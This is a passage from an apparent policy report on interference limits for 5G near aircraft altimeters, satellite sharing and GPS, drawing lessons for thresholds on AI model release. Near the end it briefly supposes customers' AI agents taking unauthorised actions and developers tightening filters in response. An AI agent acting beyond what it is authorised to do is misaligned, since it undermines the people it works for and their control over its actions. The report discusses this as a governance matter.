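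Pilots read this height, and automatic systems act on it. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), landing systems use it in poor visibility to time raising the nose and reducing power. Other systems use it to warn of high ground or nearby aircraft. A false reading can be more dangerous than none, because the automation may respond before the pilots notice the error. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines jet crashed near Amsterdam after a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to cut the engines' power. 5G did not yet exist, but an American pilots' union cited the crash to the FAA as a warning of what a false height reading can cause.

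Altimeters use frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. Until 2020 the neighbouring frequencies were used mostly by satellites, whose signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft. A 5G base station's signal is much stronger and can disturb an altimeter in two ways. The main signal, though on a lower frequency, can overwhelm a receiver whose filters don't block it well enough. The base station also leaks a little power into the altimeter's band. A better filter on the aircraft can't remove this leakage without also removing the echo. Stronger filtering can block more of the main signal, but Redman and colleagues note that it makes the altimeter less accurate.

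### How the calculation runs

Engineers estimate the interference by following the power from the transmitter to the receiver. An antenna's *gain* is how much it concentrates power in a given direction. In decibels, the calculation is:

interference received = transmitter power + gains of both antennas − path loss − filter losses

The altimeter passes if the result is no higher than the level it can tolerate, less a safety margin of 6 dB.

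Path loss is the weakening of a signal as it spreads out. In open space, the loss in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(4π*df*/*c*), where *d* is the distance, *f* is the frequency and *c* is the speed of light. At 4,000 MHz and 100 metres, the loss is about 84.5 dB, a factor of roughly 280 million. Doubling the distance adds 6 dB because the same power spreads over four times the area. The 6 dB margin therefore has the same effect as requiring twice the distance.

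Suppose a base station's power and antenna gain together come to 65 dBm (65 dB above one milliwatt, or about 3,200 watts). That is the American limit for each megahertz of a 5G signal in these bands; the other figures here are invented. The signal loses 84.5 dB over 100 metres, the altimeter's antenna adds nothing in that direction, and its filter removes another 40 dB. The interference at 100 metres is therefore 65 − 84.5 − 40 = −59.5 dBm. If the altimeter can tolerate −50 dBm, the limit with the 6 dB margin is −56 dBm, and it passes by 3.5 dB. At 50 metres the interference rises to −53.5 dBm, so the altimeter fails the test, although it would still work because the interference is below −50 dBm. It would pass the test down to about 67 metres and keep working down to about 33.

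### The first dispute

In March 2020 the FCC opened the lower C-band, from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz, to 5G. Seven months later RTCA, an American nonprofit that develops aviation standards, published an assessment of the risk to altimeters. RTCA examined the frequencies and power levels in the FCC's order and concluded that 5G would cause harmful interference on every type of civil aircraft, from airliners to helicopters.

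Wireless companies objected to several of RTCA's inputs, including the 6 dB margin it added to already pessimistic conditions. Aviation groups could cite a handbook from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that recommends 6 to 10 dB for safety systems. RTCA's margin is at the bottom of that range, but we can't tell from the handbook whether the rest of the calculation was already cautious enough.

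Another disputed assumption was that an aircraft might roll 20 degrees at very low height. Rolling tips the altimeter's antenna away from the ground and towards any transmitter at the side. A Boeing 737 has a wingspan of about 117 feet, so a 20-degree roll puts one wingtip about 20 feet below its normal position. That makes the assumption implausible for an airliner just above the runway. It is easier to defend for a helicopter, or for an aircraft turning away from an obstacle in an emergency, when an accurate height reading matters most.

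RTCA also pooled its data on altimeters and set one tolerance for a group of models. If the weakest model sets the group's limit, the result can look alarming even when most aircraft carry better equipment. Pooling makes sense if a regulator can't tell which altimeter is approaching which tower. Once the regulator can tell, replacing the weakest models may be cheaper than restricting every transmitter.

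These inputs compound as described earlier, so objecting to each one separately understates their combined effect. But a filing from GAMA (2020), the association of small-aircraft manufacturers, records that in December 2020 aviation groups proposed measures the new licence holders could take to protect altimeters while the networks went ahead, rather than asking the FCC to abandon 5G.

### Limits near airports

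The two sides still disagreed when the first networks were ready. In December 2021 the FAA cited RTCA's findings in an order to airlines, then warned that altimeters might be unreliable at airports where aircraft land in very poor visibility. AT&T and Verizon began service in January 2022 with limits on their transmitters around airports. They reached full power there more than a year late, and many aircraft operators had to modify their altimeters.

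By July 2023 all 21 licence holders in the band had promised to limit their signals. Redman and colleagues report that the wireless companies agreed to restrict signals above the horizon and to keep leakage into the altimeter band to −48 dBm per megahertz, measured before the antenna. The FCC's legal limit was −13 dBm, which is 35 dB higher, or about 3,200 times as much power. Calculations for the same base station could therefore give very different results depending on whether they used the legal limit or the companies' promises.

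An individual told the FAA in 2026 that a new rule might be unnecessary because no systemic interference had occurred. The absence of such interference is good evidence that the promises and the modified altimeters were effective in combination, but not that the legal limits would have been safe.

Measurements of real equipment partly supported the wireless industry. A joint programme of American agencies studied 5G and altimeters, as did Europe's Electronic Communications Committee, in work that included ECC Report 362. CTIA, the American wireless trade association, cited both sets of studies and said recent studies showed filters working better than expected. However, the European findings don't transfer directly to the United States, because Europe plans low- or medium-power networks for the band just below the altimeters.

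Redman and colleagues were less reassured about leakage, and wrote that the telecoms industry's own understanding of it was incomplete. They calculated how much a base station could leak if its amplifier ran without the usual correction for distortion. An unwanted signal could start 18 dB below the 65 dBm main signal and lose another 46 dB in the filter, which leaves 65 − 18 − 46 = 1 dBm, well above even the old legal limit. The calculation shows that measurements of well-adjusted equipment can't establish how much a faulty unit might leak. It is not an estimate of normal leakage, because working base stations do use such corrections.

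Making a model more realistic doesn't always lower its estimate. Two firms studied 5G interference with altimeters. One found that common simplifications exaggerated it, while the other found that terrain and buildings increased it. Both results are physically possible, since a building can block a signal or reflect it towards an aircraft. Both firms sell modelling software or services, so each had a commercial interest in showing that a simple calculation was not good enough.

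### The fight over the upper C-band

In July 2025 Congress ordered the FCC to auction at least 100 MHz of the *upper C-band*, from 3.98 to 4.2 GHz, within two years. This would bring 5G much closer to the frequencies altimeters use, and no existing altimeter could tolerate the interference. In January 2026 the FAA proposed requiring every altimeter in use in the contiguous United States to withstand a set level of interference at each nearby frequency.

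The FAA based those levels on the best filtering that current technology could achieve without making altimeters perform worse. It then checked whether an altimeter that met them would be safe near a 5G tower. By then the two industries agreed on many assumptions, including 5G transmission at full power and a maximum transmitter height of 450 feet. They disagreed mainly about how to model an aircraft passing a tower.

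CTIA (2026) complained that the aviation side's modelling inputs were "worsening" and did not match its earlier ones. In March, Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless, Aviation Industries Still Disagree on Some Proposed Upper C-band Rules* (2026) reported CTIA's view that some assumptions went beyond a worst case and added restrictions without improving safety. The table lists the assumptions CTIA wanted to change and the effect of changing each one alone, calculated from the FAA's figures.

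| Assumption | FAA's proposal | CTIA's request | Effect of CTIA's request on calculated interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the side of a transmitter | 35 feet | 300 feet | 18.7 dB lower |
| Closest distance above a transmitter | 35 feet | 50 feet | 3.1 dB lower |
| Leakage from several base stations at once | 6 dB added | Nothing added | 6 dB lower |
| Direction of the altimeter's antenna | Ignored | Count its weaker reception to the side, with a bank of at most 25 degrees | Lower, by an amount that depends on the antenna |

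The sideways distance matters most, because interference at 300 feet is about 1/73 as strong as at 35 feet. CTIA took the 300-foot figure from FAA advice on how far an aircraft that has lost an engine should stay from obstacles. The manufacturer Embraer added that Brazil's aviation regulator had once judged 35 feet too conservative.

But Lockheed Martin wanted a shorter, more pessimistic distance than 35 feet, because drones could fly within 10 feet of a base station, where the interference would be about 12 times as strong. The FAA stopped at 35 feet because that is about the distance from the altimeter, in the middle of the aircraft, to the wingtip on the smallest airliners. At closer distances, the danger of hitting the tower outweighs the danger of a wrong reading.

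### Once in a billion flight hours

Aviation groups defended the FAA's caution as normal practice. They pointed out that regulators certify many critical systems on the basis that a catastrophic failure will happen "no more than once in a billion flight hours", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *FAA Rules could Hinder Upper C-band Use, Mobile Industry Fears* (2026). The groups counted nearly 41,000 aircraft that would need new altimeters. Assuming each flew 1,000 hours a year, that rate would mean about one catastrophic failure every 24 years across the fleet.

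Nobody could confirm such a rate by waiting for accidents, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take this imaginary fleet 73 years. A Monte Carlo simulation could cover those hours quickly, but it would have little data on the rarest combinations of aircraft, tower and weather.

But the standard does not by itself justify each of the FAA's assumptions. It limits how often catastrophes may happen but does not specify how close to a tower the calculation should assume an aircraft comes. If only one case of serious interference in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, interference once in a million flight hours would meet the standard. CTIA could therefore accept the standard and still argue that a 35-foot encounter with every other condition at its worst was too rare to matter.

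The best reply to that argument is that the risks are not independent. Airliners usually carry two or three altimeters so that one can fail safely, but a strong outside signal may disturb them all at once. The FAA also explained that it did not rely on typical conditions because a tower is fixed, so one under the approach to an airport or heliport would raise the risk for every flight there. The FAA does not let safety in one place make up for danger in another.

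Redman and colleagues also chose a worst-case analysis over a probabilistic one. They assumed that the altimeter was 35 feet from the transmitter and that the transmitter was operating at its legal limits, and they left time out of the calculation. They worked at Texas A&M University's engineering research agency with FAA sponsorship, but the analysis does not represent FAA policy. The Department of Transportation published it in August 2026, after the rules were final.

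Leaving out the length of exposure is a large simplification. An airliner that passed 35 feet above an antenna at 140 knots would be within 70 feet of it for only about half a second, and altimeters can tolerate some brief disturbances. Redman and colleagues accept that exposure time should matter, but they left it out because the FAA's tolerance levels describe what an altimeter must withstand while meeting its performance requirements in all operating conditions. Ignoring exposure time is reasonable for a helicopter, which can hover beside a rooftop transmitter, but probably too strict for a passing jet.

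They found that 5G's main signal at full power would be safe for the new altimeters. They also found that leakage at the old limit of −13 dBm would not be safe, but that a limit of −30 dBm, measured after the antenna had concentrated the power, would protect the altimeters.

### What the final rules changed

The FCC adopted its rules on 22 July 2026, and the FAA signed its own two days later. The FCC's *Report and Order, Order of Proposed Modification, and Order on Reconsideration* (2026) makes 160 MHz available, from 3.98 to 4.14 GHz. The next 20 MHz is an empty *guard band*, and the 40 MHz between that and the altimeters remains for satellites. The gap between 5G and the altimeters therefore shrinks from 220 MHz to 60 MHz.

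Aviation and wireless groups had jointly told the FCC that 5G could safely use frequencies up to 4.16 GHz. The guard band is meant to protect the remaining satellite services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-band Transition Order* (2026), so concern for altimeters doesn't seem to be why wireless companies got 20 MHz less than that. Altimeters still benefit from the extra separation.

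The FCC set the limits that the FAA needed for its calculation. A base station may transmit up to 65 dBm per megahertz, from no higher than 450 feet above the ground. Its leakage into the altimeter band may not exceed −46 dBm before the antenna or −28.4 dBm after it. The FCC also applied the leakage limit to the lower C-band.

The FAA starts its final calculation with these limits. It halves the power because a base station splits its signal between two *polarisations* (orientations of the radio wave) and the FAA's tolerance levels apply to one. It then calculates the signal's strength at 35 feet, in decibels relative to one watt per square metre per megahertz, and adds the allowances.

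| Step | Main 5G signal | Leakage into the altimeter band |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit, after the antenna | 65 dBm | −28.4 dBm |
| In one polarisation | 62 dBm | −31.4 dBm |
| Strength at 35 feet | 0.4 | −93 |
| Safety margin | +6 | +6 |
| Several base stations | Not applied | +5 |
| Total | 6.4 | −82 |
| Level the altimeter must tolerate | 9.5 | −82 |
| Room left | 3.1 dB | None |

The FAA kept the 35-foot figure. Its own rules require airliners to clear obstacles by that height after losing an engine on take-off. The advice CTIA had cited applies outside airports, and inside them the FAA recommends only 200 feet of sideways clearance. Its heliport guidance allows buildings or antennas as close as 45 feet from the centre of a small heliport. Terrain warnings also have to work when an aircraft is somewhere it should not be, so normal separation is a poor guide. The FAA added that earlier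 studies, including Brazil's, had covered only some uses of altimeters. The American studies had also relied on the companies' promises to limit signals above the horizon, and the new FCC rules contain no such limit.

The 6 dB margin also stayed. Wireless companies had contested it after the RTCA report, but nobody asked for a smaller one this time. The FAA wants the margin because mobile companies don't build base stations to aviation standards, and to cover unforeseen problems. The other allowances serve different purposes, so the margin doesn't obviously duplicate them.

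CTIA won a small concession from the FAA, which cut its allowance for multiple base stations from 6 dB to 5 dB. CTIA had surveyed nearly 12,500 towers and found that over 88 per cent had one base station, over 11 per cent had two and only one tower had three. The FAA kept an allowance for three transmitters because its own records showed more than 230 places with that many. Three equal sources add 4.8 dB, close to the 5 dB it adopted. It dropped the sixth decibel because more distant transmitters could not add as much power as one 35 feet away. With the original allowance, the leakage would have been 1 dB above what the altimeter must tolerate.

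The FAA refused to allow for the altimeter antenna's weaker reception from the side. No rule specifies how much weaker it must be, and base stations may legally transmit in any direction. CTIA's complaint that the FAA went beyond a worst case is strongest here. The FAA accepted that signals from transmitters stacked on a tower add up less for an aircraft above them, and justified its 5 dB by considering an aircraft alongside. But an altimeter antenna points down, so it receives most strongly from a tower below. The calculation combines the full number of transmitters with the antenna's most sensitive direction, two conditions that a level aircraft can't meet in full at the same time.

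Correcting this would have required new rules for altimeter antennas, with no obvious benefit to mobile companies, which got the full power they wanted. They had already promised to limit leakage to −48 dBm before the antenna, 2 dB stricter than the new limit, and nobody gave the FAA specific information about any burden this had caused. Filtering may become harder now that 5G is moving closer to the altimeters' frequencies, but these rules did not restrict access to the band as CTIA had warned the assumptions would.

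The largest change was to the legal limit on leakage, which fell from −13 to −46 dBm. This cut the permitted leakage by a factor of about 2,000 and brought it close to what companies had already promised, so the FAA could rely on a realistic value in a worst-case calculation. An AI developer could do something similar with a filter on its own servers if outsiders could check that the filter stayed on and worked, but not for a model that people download and run themselves.

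The FAA also turned down requests for more caution. Pilots and manufacturers wanted tolerance levels for aircraft above 500 feet, where the echo is weaker and the altimeter more sensitive. The FAA replied that no tower may exceed 450 feet, so 5G signals would weaken as the aircraft climbed. Because hills could undermine this reasoning, it checked the ground around existing antennas and found little variation. It also relaxed the requirement between 4.17 and 4.18 GHz, where there will be no 5G, after Honeywell's tests suggested that altimeters could not meet it.

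### Deadlines and rebates

Scheduled airlines operating under the FAA's main airline rules, and larger foreign airliners, must have new altimeters by 30 December 2030. Mobile companies may begin using the upper C-band the next day. Other aircraft have until 31 October 2034. The FAA had proposed a two-year gap between the deadlines but extended it in response to comments. The three largest mobile companies have said they are prepared to extend their promises in the lower C-band, which were due to end in January 2028, until the upper band opens.

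For nearly four years, some smaller aircraft may fly with old altimeters near full-power 5G. The FAA can restrict how they use those altimeters, for example in poor visibility. It put airliners first because they carry most of the public and make most of the bad-weather landings that depend on altimeters. The FAA weighed likelihoods and numbers of people when it set this timetable, though it would not do so when it set the signal levels.

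The winners of the 5G auction will pay for most of the new equipment, but not for spare altimeters. The FCC expects rebates of $3.83 billion to $5.71 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Airline Rebates Could Reach $5.7 Billion After Upper C-Band Auction* (2026). About 58,000 altimeters need replacing, and the FAA estimates the cost at $80,000 to $120,000 each for aeroplanes and $40,000 each for helicopters. The FCC estimated rebates of $2.21 billion for the aircraft with the first deadline, without a cap, and capped rebates for the rest at $3.5 billion.

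Foreign operators don't qualify either, and the FAA's figures imply that they will pay about $1 billion to $1.5 billion themselves. Some American operators had already paid to modify their altimeters after the first dispute and will now have to replace them. *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the FCC was still working out the scheme's details.

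## Satellites and GPS: limiting signal power or limiting harm to the service

The altimeter rules limit the power that reaches an aircraft as a proxy for the main concern, a wrong height reading. Power is useful as a proxy because engineers can calculate it before anything goes wrong. A regulator can instead limit the outcome, such as the number of hours a year in which a service fails. The FCC moved toward limiting outcomes for GPS in 2020 and for satellite internet in 2026. Both times, established users objected that the new approach protected them too little.

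### What extra noise does to a service

If the interference-to-noise ratio (I/N) is *r* dB, interference raises the total noise in a receiver by 10 × log₁₀(1 + 10^(*r*/10)) dB. The rise is about 1 dB at an I/N of −6 dB, as mentioned earlier, and about 0.37 dB at −10.5 dB.

Neither figure measures whether anyone loses service. A television link with a 3 dB margin still shows a perfect picture after a 1 dB rise in noise, but if heavy rain has reduced that margin to 0.5 dB, the same rise cuts the picture off. Many newer links use *adaptive coding and modulation*, which sends data more slowly when the signal is weak, so interference slows them before it disconnects them. A noise limit treats all these links alike, while an outcome limit allows more interference to the links that can cope with it.

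### Power limits from the 1990s

Geostationary satellites orbit once a day, about 36,000 km above the equator, so they appear to stand still and a dish can point at one permanently. Companies such as SES, Viasat and DirecTV use them for television and internet service. Fleets like SpaceX's Starlink fly much lower and move across the sky. Both kinds use some of the same frequencies, and a low satellite is most likely to interfere with a dish's reception when it passes near the line between the dish and its geostationary satellite.

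In the late 1990s, engineers devised limits on *equivalent power flux density* (EPFD). EPFD is the total power that a satellite fleet delivers to a receiving station, adjusted for how well the station's antenna picks up signals from each direction. Governments adopted the limits in 2000 through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio. According to the FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), the engineers based the limits on theoretical designs for the low-orbit fleets of that time.

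Operators comply mainly by reducing power, limiting how many satellites serve one place on the same frequency, and stopping a satellite from serving a place when, seen from there, it comes too close to a geostationary satellite. The smallest permitted angle between the two satellites is called the *avoidance angle*. At first, Starlink could use only one satellite per place and frequency, with an avoidance angle of 10 degrees.

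### How the calculation became stricter than the limits

Operators use ITU software to prove compliance, and the software makes pessimistic assumptions of its own. It assumes a ground antenna that picks up a lot of power from the side. Amazon, which has its own low-orbit fleet, estimates that this overstates sideways interference by 7.7 dB, a factor of about six. The software also assumes that the worst-placed satellite, often the one nearest the geostationary satellites, always serves a given location, though real operators don't choose satellites that way. Viasat argued that the software's method may sometimes underestimate interference, and the FCC left that dispute unresolved.

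The limits are also cautious because they set different power levels for different percentages of time, and no real fleet can reach all of them at once. A fleet that meets the tightest limit therefore stays below the others. In a study that Amazon submitted, a fleet's calculated power was up to 30 dB (a factor of 1,000) below the limit for brief interference in part of one band.

The FCC compared these limits with the protection that geostationary satellites get from each other. The ITU presumes that interference between geostationary satellites is negligible once they are 6 or 8 degrees apart, depending on the band. An American study found that they would have to be at least 25 or 46 degrees apart to get as much protection from each other as the EPFD limits give them. Viasat objected that a fixed neighbour causes constant interference, while a moving fleet's interference varies. That makes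 the comparison rough, but it doesn't obviously explain such a large gap.

SES, which opposed scrapping the limits, agreed that they were too strict in the upper part of one band. It defended the other limits, which it calculated were roughly equivalent to an interference-to-noise ratio of −12.2 dB, the figure in one ITU recommendation. Amazon cited another ITU recommendation that allows −6 dB, about four times as much interference. Viasat replied that the −6 dB figure covers noise from all satellite systems together.

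### SpaceX's measurements

SpaceX asked the FCC to replace the EPFD limits. To support its request, it ran Starlink beyond them in Romania, Colombia, Nigeria, Jordan and Botswana, and measured the effect on geostationary customers' equipment. In one test, eight satellites served the same area at once, with an avoidance angle of 4 degrees. Noise rose by less than 0.1 dB on average, which the FCC translates into a loss of less than about 0.7 per cent of the link's *throughput*, the amount of data it carries. In Colombia, similar settings increased the share of time the link was unavailable by about 0.05 percentage points.

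SpaceX had a large commercial interest in these results, although Colombia, Jordan and Nigeria jointly submitted the reports on the tests in their countries. Opponents pointed out that the tests covered only one of the two frequency bands and less than a full year of rain. SpaceX had also placed the receiving dish at the centre of the geostationary satellite's beam, where the wanted signal is strongest. Viasat called a SpaceX study "bad science", according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Still at Odds on Sharing Rules with SES, Viasat* (2026), and DirecTV asked the FCC to arrange independent tests.

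The FCC answered that nobody else had submitted any measurements, although SES and Eutelsat could have tested their own moving fleets. It declined to run its own tests because they would take time and might not change the result. The opponents' lack of measurements is a fair criticism, but it doesn't fill the gaps in SpaceX's evidence. The absence of rain from that evidence matters most for the unavailability figure, since a little extra noise is most likely to break a link that bad weather has already weakened.

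DirecTV submitted simulations instead. For one ground station in Oregon, it first estimated 0.0833 percentage points of added unavailability, then revised the estimate to 0.03. In another analysis, assuming that Starlink always used the highest satellite in the sky more than doubled the brief interference. A simulation for Lima, with the same number of satellites and avoidance angle as SpaceX's main tests, produced more than 0.1 percentage points of added unavailability.

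When simulations disagreed with the test they modeled, the FCC was inclined to believe the test, because it depended on fewer assumptions. This is sensible for Bogotá, where SpaceX took its measurements, but those measurements can't establish what would happen in Lima. The FCC's better answer was that it would not allow any settings that broke its new limits.

### The limits the FCC adopted

On 30 April 2026 the FCC adopted a mixture of outcome limits and simpler rules. (The last column classifies them in this report's terms.)

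| Requirement | Applies to | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average throughput loss of at most 3 per cent | Links that can adapt | Outcome |
| At most 0.1 percentage points of added unavailability, or about 8.8 hours a year | All links | Outcome |
| I/N of at most −10.5 dB for 80 per cent of the time | Links that cannot adapt | Proxy |
| Avoidance angle of at least 3 degrees | All fleets using the new rules | Restriction on operation |

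Companies must first try in good faith to negotiate their own arrangements. A fleet operator that reaches an agreement with a geostationary company can leave that company's links out of its calculations. Operators may also keep to the old EPFD limits.

The 3 per cent figure already applied in some higher frequency bands internationally and between low-orbit fleets in the United States, and nobody had proposed a different one. For unavailability, the FCC chose a limit of 0.1 percentage points over the 0.4 that Amazon supported. It also considered limiting the relative increase, but thought this would be too volatile. A link whose availability falls from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent has twice the downtime, but that adds only 53 minutes a year.

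The FCC kept a noise limit for television because a broadcast goes to everyone in the same form and can't lower its data rate for one town where it is raining. The picture is fine until it fails, so there is no gradual loss of throughput to measure. For steady interference, the noise limit is close to the throughput limit for other links. If a 0.1 dB rise in noise reduces throughput by 0.7 per cent, the 0.37 dB rise at an interference-to-noise ratio of −10.5 dB would reduce it by about 2.6 per cent.

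DirecTV's simulations suggest that the noise limit will often be the one that restricts a fleet. With 40 Starlink satellites serving one area in Oregon, the added unavailability was 0.016 points, but the noise exceeded −10.5 dB for too much of the time. The noise was also too high for too long in every other case DirecTV simulated for that band, including all those that met the 0.1-point limit on added unavailability. For television, the reform may therefore matter more for replacing one proxy with a looser one than for limiting the outcome itself.

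The avoidance angle is even cruder. Three degrees on either side is just enough to keep low satellites out of the main beam of a 30 cm dish. The FCC conceded that this might restrict fleets more than necessary, but wanted the extra protection while it reviewed each operator's fuller calculations.

### What an average can hide

Eutelsat objected that a customer could lose 13.62 per cent of throughput for 1 per cent of the day, or about 14 minutes, without breaking the 3 per cent limit. That would add only 0.14 percentage points to the average daily loss. A link that lost half its throughput for 86 minutes every day would average a 3 per cent loss, and it would not breach the limit on unavailability as long as the connection stayed up.

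The FCC replied that Eutelsat's example would arise only if both companies' customers needed all their capacity at the same moment and a business customer used a small, sensitive dish. It refused to base general limits on "a combination of unlikely events and worst-case scenarios". These conditions make Eutelsat's example less worrying, but if a bad hour did occur, it would not show up in an average. A separate limit on how slow a link may become, and for how long, would have covered such an hour.

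SES raised a similar problem for customers who pay for very reliable links. It said a 1.2-metre dish could achieve 99.98 per cent availability, or about 1.8 hours of downtime a year. Losing the full 0.1 points would raise that to about 10.5 hours. The FCC expected a much smaller increase, because large dishes pick up little interference from the side and operators must choose settings that protect the most sensitive link. SpaceX estimated that the effect on 98 per cent of ordinary customers' links would be at most a tenth of the limit. Larger dishes do reduce interference in the way the FCC described, but the estimate of how much margin they leave comes from SpaceX, which has an interest in the outcome.

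The FCC also did not limit the combined interference from several fleets. It thought fleets would have to avoid interfering with each other, which would also reduce their joint effect on geostationary links, and it warned against "piling worst-case assumptions on top of one another". That is a good reason not to add up every fleet's maximum, but without any combined limit, total interference could keep growing even if each fleet met its own limit. Total risk can grow in the same way when successive open-weight AI models each add a little.

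### Who would notice a breach

SES argued that nobody could tell in practice whether a fleet was causing more than the permitted loss. A customer whose connection slows during a storm can't know how much of the slowdown came from a passing satellite. The FCC replied that the old limits were no easier to police, and that SES itself had described a prolonged interference problem under them.

The new rules mostly avoid this difficulty by checking predictions instead of customers' connections. Before starting service, an operator calculates its effect on a set of reference links. It may start while the FCC is still reviewing the calculation, provided it causes no harmful interference. SpaceX submitted the initial set of 328 links, which it took from ITU and FCC records after filtering out dishes smaller than 45 cm and specialised equipment such as terminals on moving vehicles. The FCC noted that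 the critics had offered no set of their own, and in May the FCC (2026) asked for comments on revising SpaceX's set.

In practice, therefore, the outcome limits apply to a company's predictions about its own fleet. This is still an improvement in one respect, because the predictions are about lost service, which customers care about, and outsiders can dispute the choice of links. But a fleet could pass every calculation and still harm a kind of customer whose links aren't on the list.

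### Billions in benefits, and almost no costs

FCC staff estimated net benefits of $1.6 billion to $19.9 billion over five years, at a 3 per cent discount rate. They assumed that satellite capacity would grow by 500 to 700 per cent, that the market's value would grow with it, and that operators would keep 58 per cent of the extra value as profit. The range is wide mainly because staff didn't know whether industry forecasters had already assumed a rule change. If they had, the benefit is at most $2.2 billion; if not, at least $15.7 billion.

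The staff put compliance costs at only $162,000. They counted no losses for geostationary companies because the order had already concluded that those companies would not suffer substantial interference, so the estimate can't help settle whether that conclusion is right. The staff rejected a report that Viasat had submitted from the consultancy Brattle Group, which predicted serious costs, for the same reason. They also criticised a study on the other side by the economist Harold Furchtgott-Roth, which appears on the website of the Alliance for Satellite Broadband. He estimated the worldwide benefit of changing the limits at $10 billion to $100 billion, but assumed price cuts of 10 to 50 per cent without justifying them.

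### The dispute after the order

DirecTV asked the FCC on 12 June to reconsider its new spectrum-sharing rules, according to the FCC's *Petitions for Reconsideration of Action in Proceeding* (2026). Dreid (2026) reported in *DirecTV Calls For FCC To Rework Spectrum Sharing Regs* that the company thought the rules gave too little protection against interference. When the FCC published the order in May, it indefinitely delayed the sections containing the new limits, pending a government review of their paperwork. The delay was less of a concern for SpaceX and Amazon because the FCC had waived the old limits for both companies early in the year.

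The order applies only in the United States. ITU rules let a country permit higher power on its own territory, but American fleets must still respect the old limits in neighbouring countries that have not agreed to higher power. ITU members are studying those limits before a world conference in Shanghai in October 2027. The limits are not on the conference's formal agenda, but Broadband Breakfast reports that experts have said they might still come up. The consultant Armand Musey thought power could probably rise safely, but warned that this might make it harder for new low-orbit fleets to enter the market.

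### GPS and the loss of one decibel

GPS receivers detect signals that come from satellites about 20,000 km away and arrive weaker than the receiver's own noise. Ligado, an American company with satellite frequencies near the GPS band, wanted to use some of them for a network of ground transmitters. An earlier version of the plan, from when the company was called LightSquared, failed in 2012 after tests showed interference with GPS.

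The Defense and Transportation departments wanted to protect receivers from any drop of more than 1 dB in their signal-to-noise ratio, which corresponds to an interference-to-noise ratio of about −6 dB. Ligado argued that regulators should instead test whether a receiver gave a wrong position. Roberson and Associates, a consultancy that Ligado paid, measured position error and found that many receivers stayed accurate after losing more than 1 dB.

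In April 2020 the FCC unanimously approved Ligado's network and rejected the 1 dB criterion as a measure of harmful interference. It limited the base stations to about 10 watts, compared with about 1,500 in the earlier plan, and required a 23 MHz gap between their signals and the GPS band. Ligado also had to repair or replace government receivers that its network disrupted.

Both measures have a weakness. A receiver in an open field can lose 1 dB without anyone noticing, so a loss of that size doesn't always harm the service. But a test of position error in good conditions would miss the loss even where it matters. Receivers average their readings over time and usually track more satellites than they need, so the position can stay accurate while this reserve shrinks. Under trees or between tall buildings, the reserve may be all that keeps the receiver working.

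Congress ordered an independent review, *Analysis of Potential Interference Issues Related to FCC Order 20-48* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2022), which concluded that neither approach effectively reduced the risk of harmful interference. Most commercial receivers for general navigation, timing, mobile phones and certified aviation would not suffer significant harm from the network as approved. High-precision receivers, which surveyors and farmers use, were the most vulnerable, although manufacturers could build ones to withstand Ligado's signals. The review also found that Ligado's user devices could disrupt Iridium satellite phone terminals up to 732 metres away.

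The FCC's approval therefore looks reasonable for most kinds of GPS receiver, but its opponents had good reason to worry about the high-precision ones. Applying a single criterion to every receiver made this difference harder to see. Replacing the vulnerable receivers might have been cheaper than blocking the network, but the reviewers doubted that the FCC's remedies would be practical for all users.

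Ligado never opened the network, so nobody learned how much harm it would have done. The company called off a planned trial in Virginia soon after the review, sued the government in 2023 for obstructing its plans, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. It then agreed to let AST SpaceMobile use its frequencies for satellite service to phones. In April 2026 the FCC refused SpaceX access to the same frequencies because it expected interference between the satellite services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Denies Satellite Firms' Requests for Spectrum Access* (2026).

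### Outcome limits for AI models

Most AI thresholds resemble the 1 dB criterion. A benchmark score is available before release, but, as the biology trials showed, it can be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. An outcome limit would cap the harm itself, such as the number of successful attacks a model makes possible in a year. That is closer to what matters, but developers and regulators would have to agree on how to count it. A satellite company can record the minutes when a link is down, but investigators often can't establish whether an attacker used AI, let alone whether the attack would have failed without it.

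Timing is a greater problem. If a satellite fleet causes too much interference, its operator can stop it by lowering the power. A developer can likewise tighten its filters if customers' agents start taking unauthorised actions, so a limit on the number of incidents is workable for harms that are frequent, small and reversible. Relying on such a limit for an engineered epidemic would be reckless, because the first recorded incident could be the epidemic itself. The limit is also a poor fit for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them after the count rises.

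For severe harms, a developer could predict the outcome for an agreed list of cases before release, as the FCC asks satellite operators to do. The list might include a novice with a laboratory, a criminal group with its own tools, and an expert team. Each would have a separate limit, so that a large effect on one could not be lost in a low average. Outsiders should help write the list, or the developer may leave out the attackers its model helps most. The predictions would be much less certain than those for satellites, because engineers can calculate how a signal spreads, but nobody has a comparable formula for what an attacker will do with a model's advice. Until such a formula exists, a cautious limit on measured ability remains useful as a backstop, much as the 3-degree rule is for satellites.

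## Who carries the cost of being wrong

People lose something whenever a limit, even one meant only as a backstop, holds back a model that would have done no harm. Without the limit, nothing is lost unless the harm happens, but that loss may be far greater. How cautious to be depends on weighing these two losses, which usually fall on different people.

### The rule behind the dispute

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *p*. It prevents an average loss of *p* × *L*, so it is worth taking when

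*p* > *C* / *L*

In an invented example, a developer could spend $50 million on safeguards that would prevent its model from helping to cause a $100 billion epidemic. The safeguards would save more than they cost, on average, if the chance of the epidemic without them were above 0.05 per cent ($50 million divided by $100 billion). An analyst using realistic assumptions puts that chance at 0.01 per cent, so the safeguards would save an average of $10 million, a fifth of their cost. A colleague using conservative assumptions puts it at 1 per cent, so the safeguards would save an average of $1 billion, 20 times their cost.

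No available test can show which analyst is right. Ruling out the 1 per cent estimate at the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 similar releases without an epidemic. If that estimate were correct, those releases would cause three epidemics on average. Laboratory trials and cyber ranges can improve the estimates for some steps of an attack, but not the estimate of how many people would attempt one.

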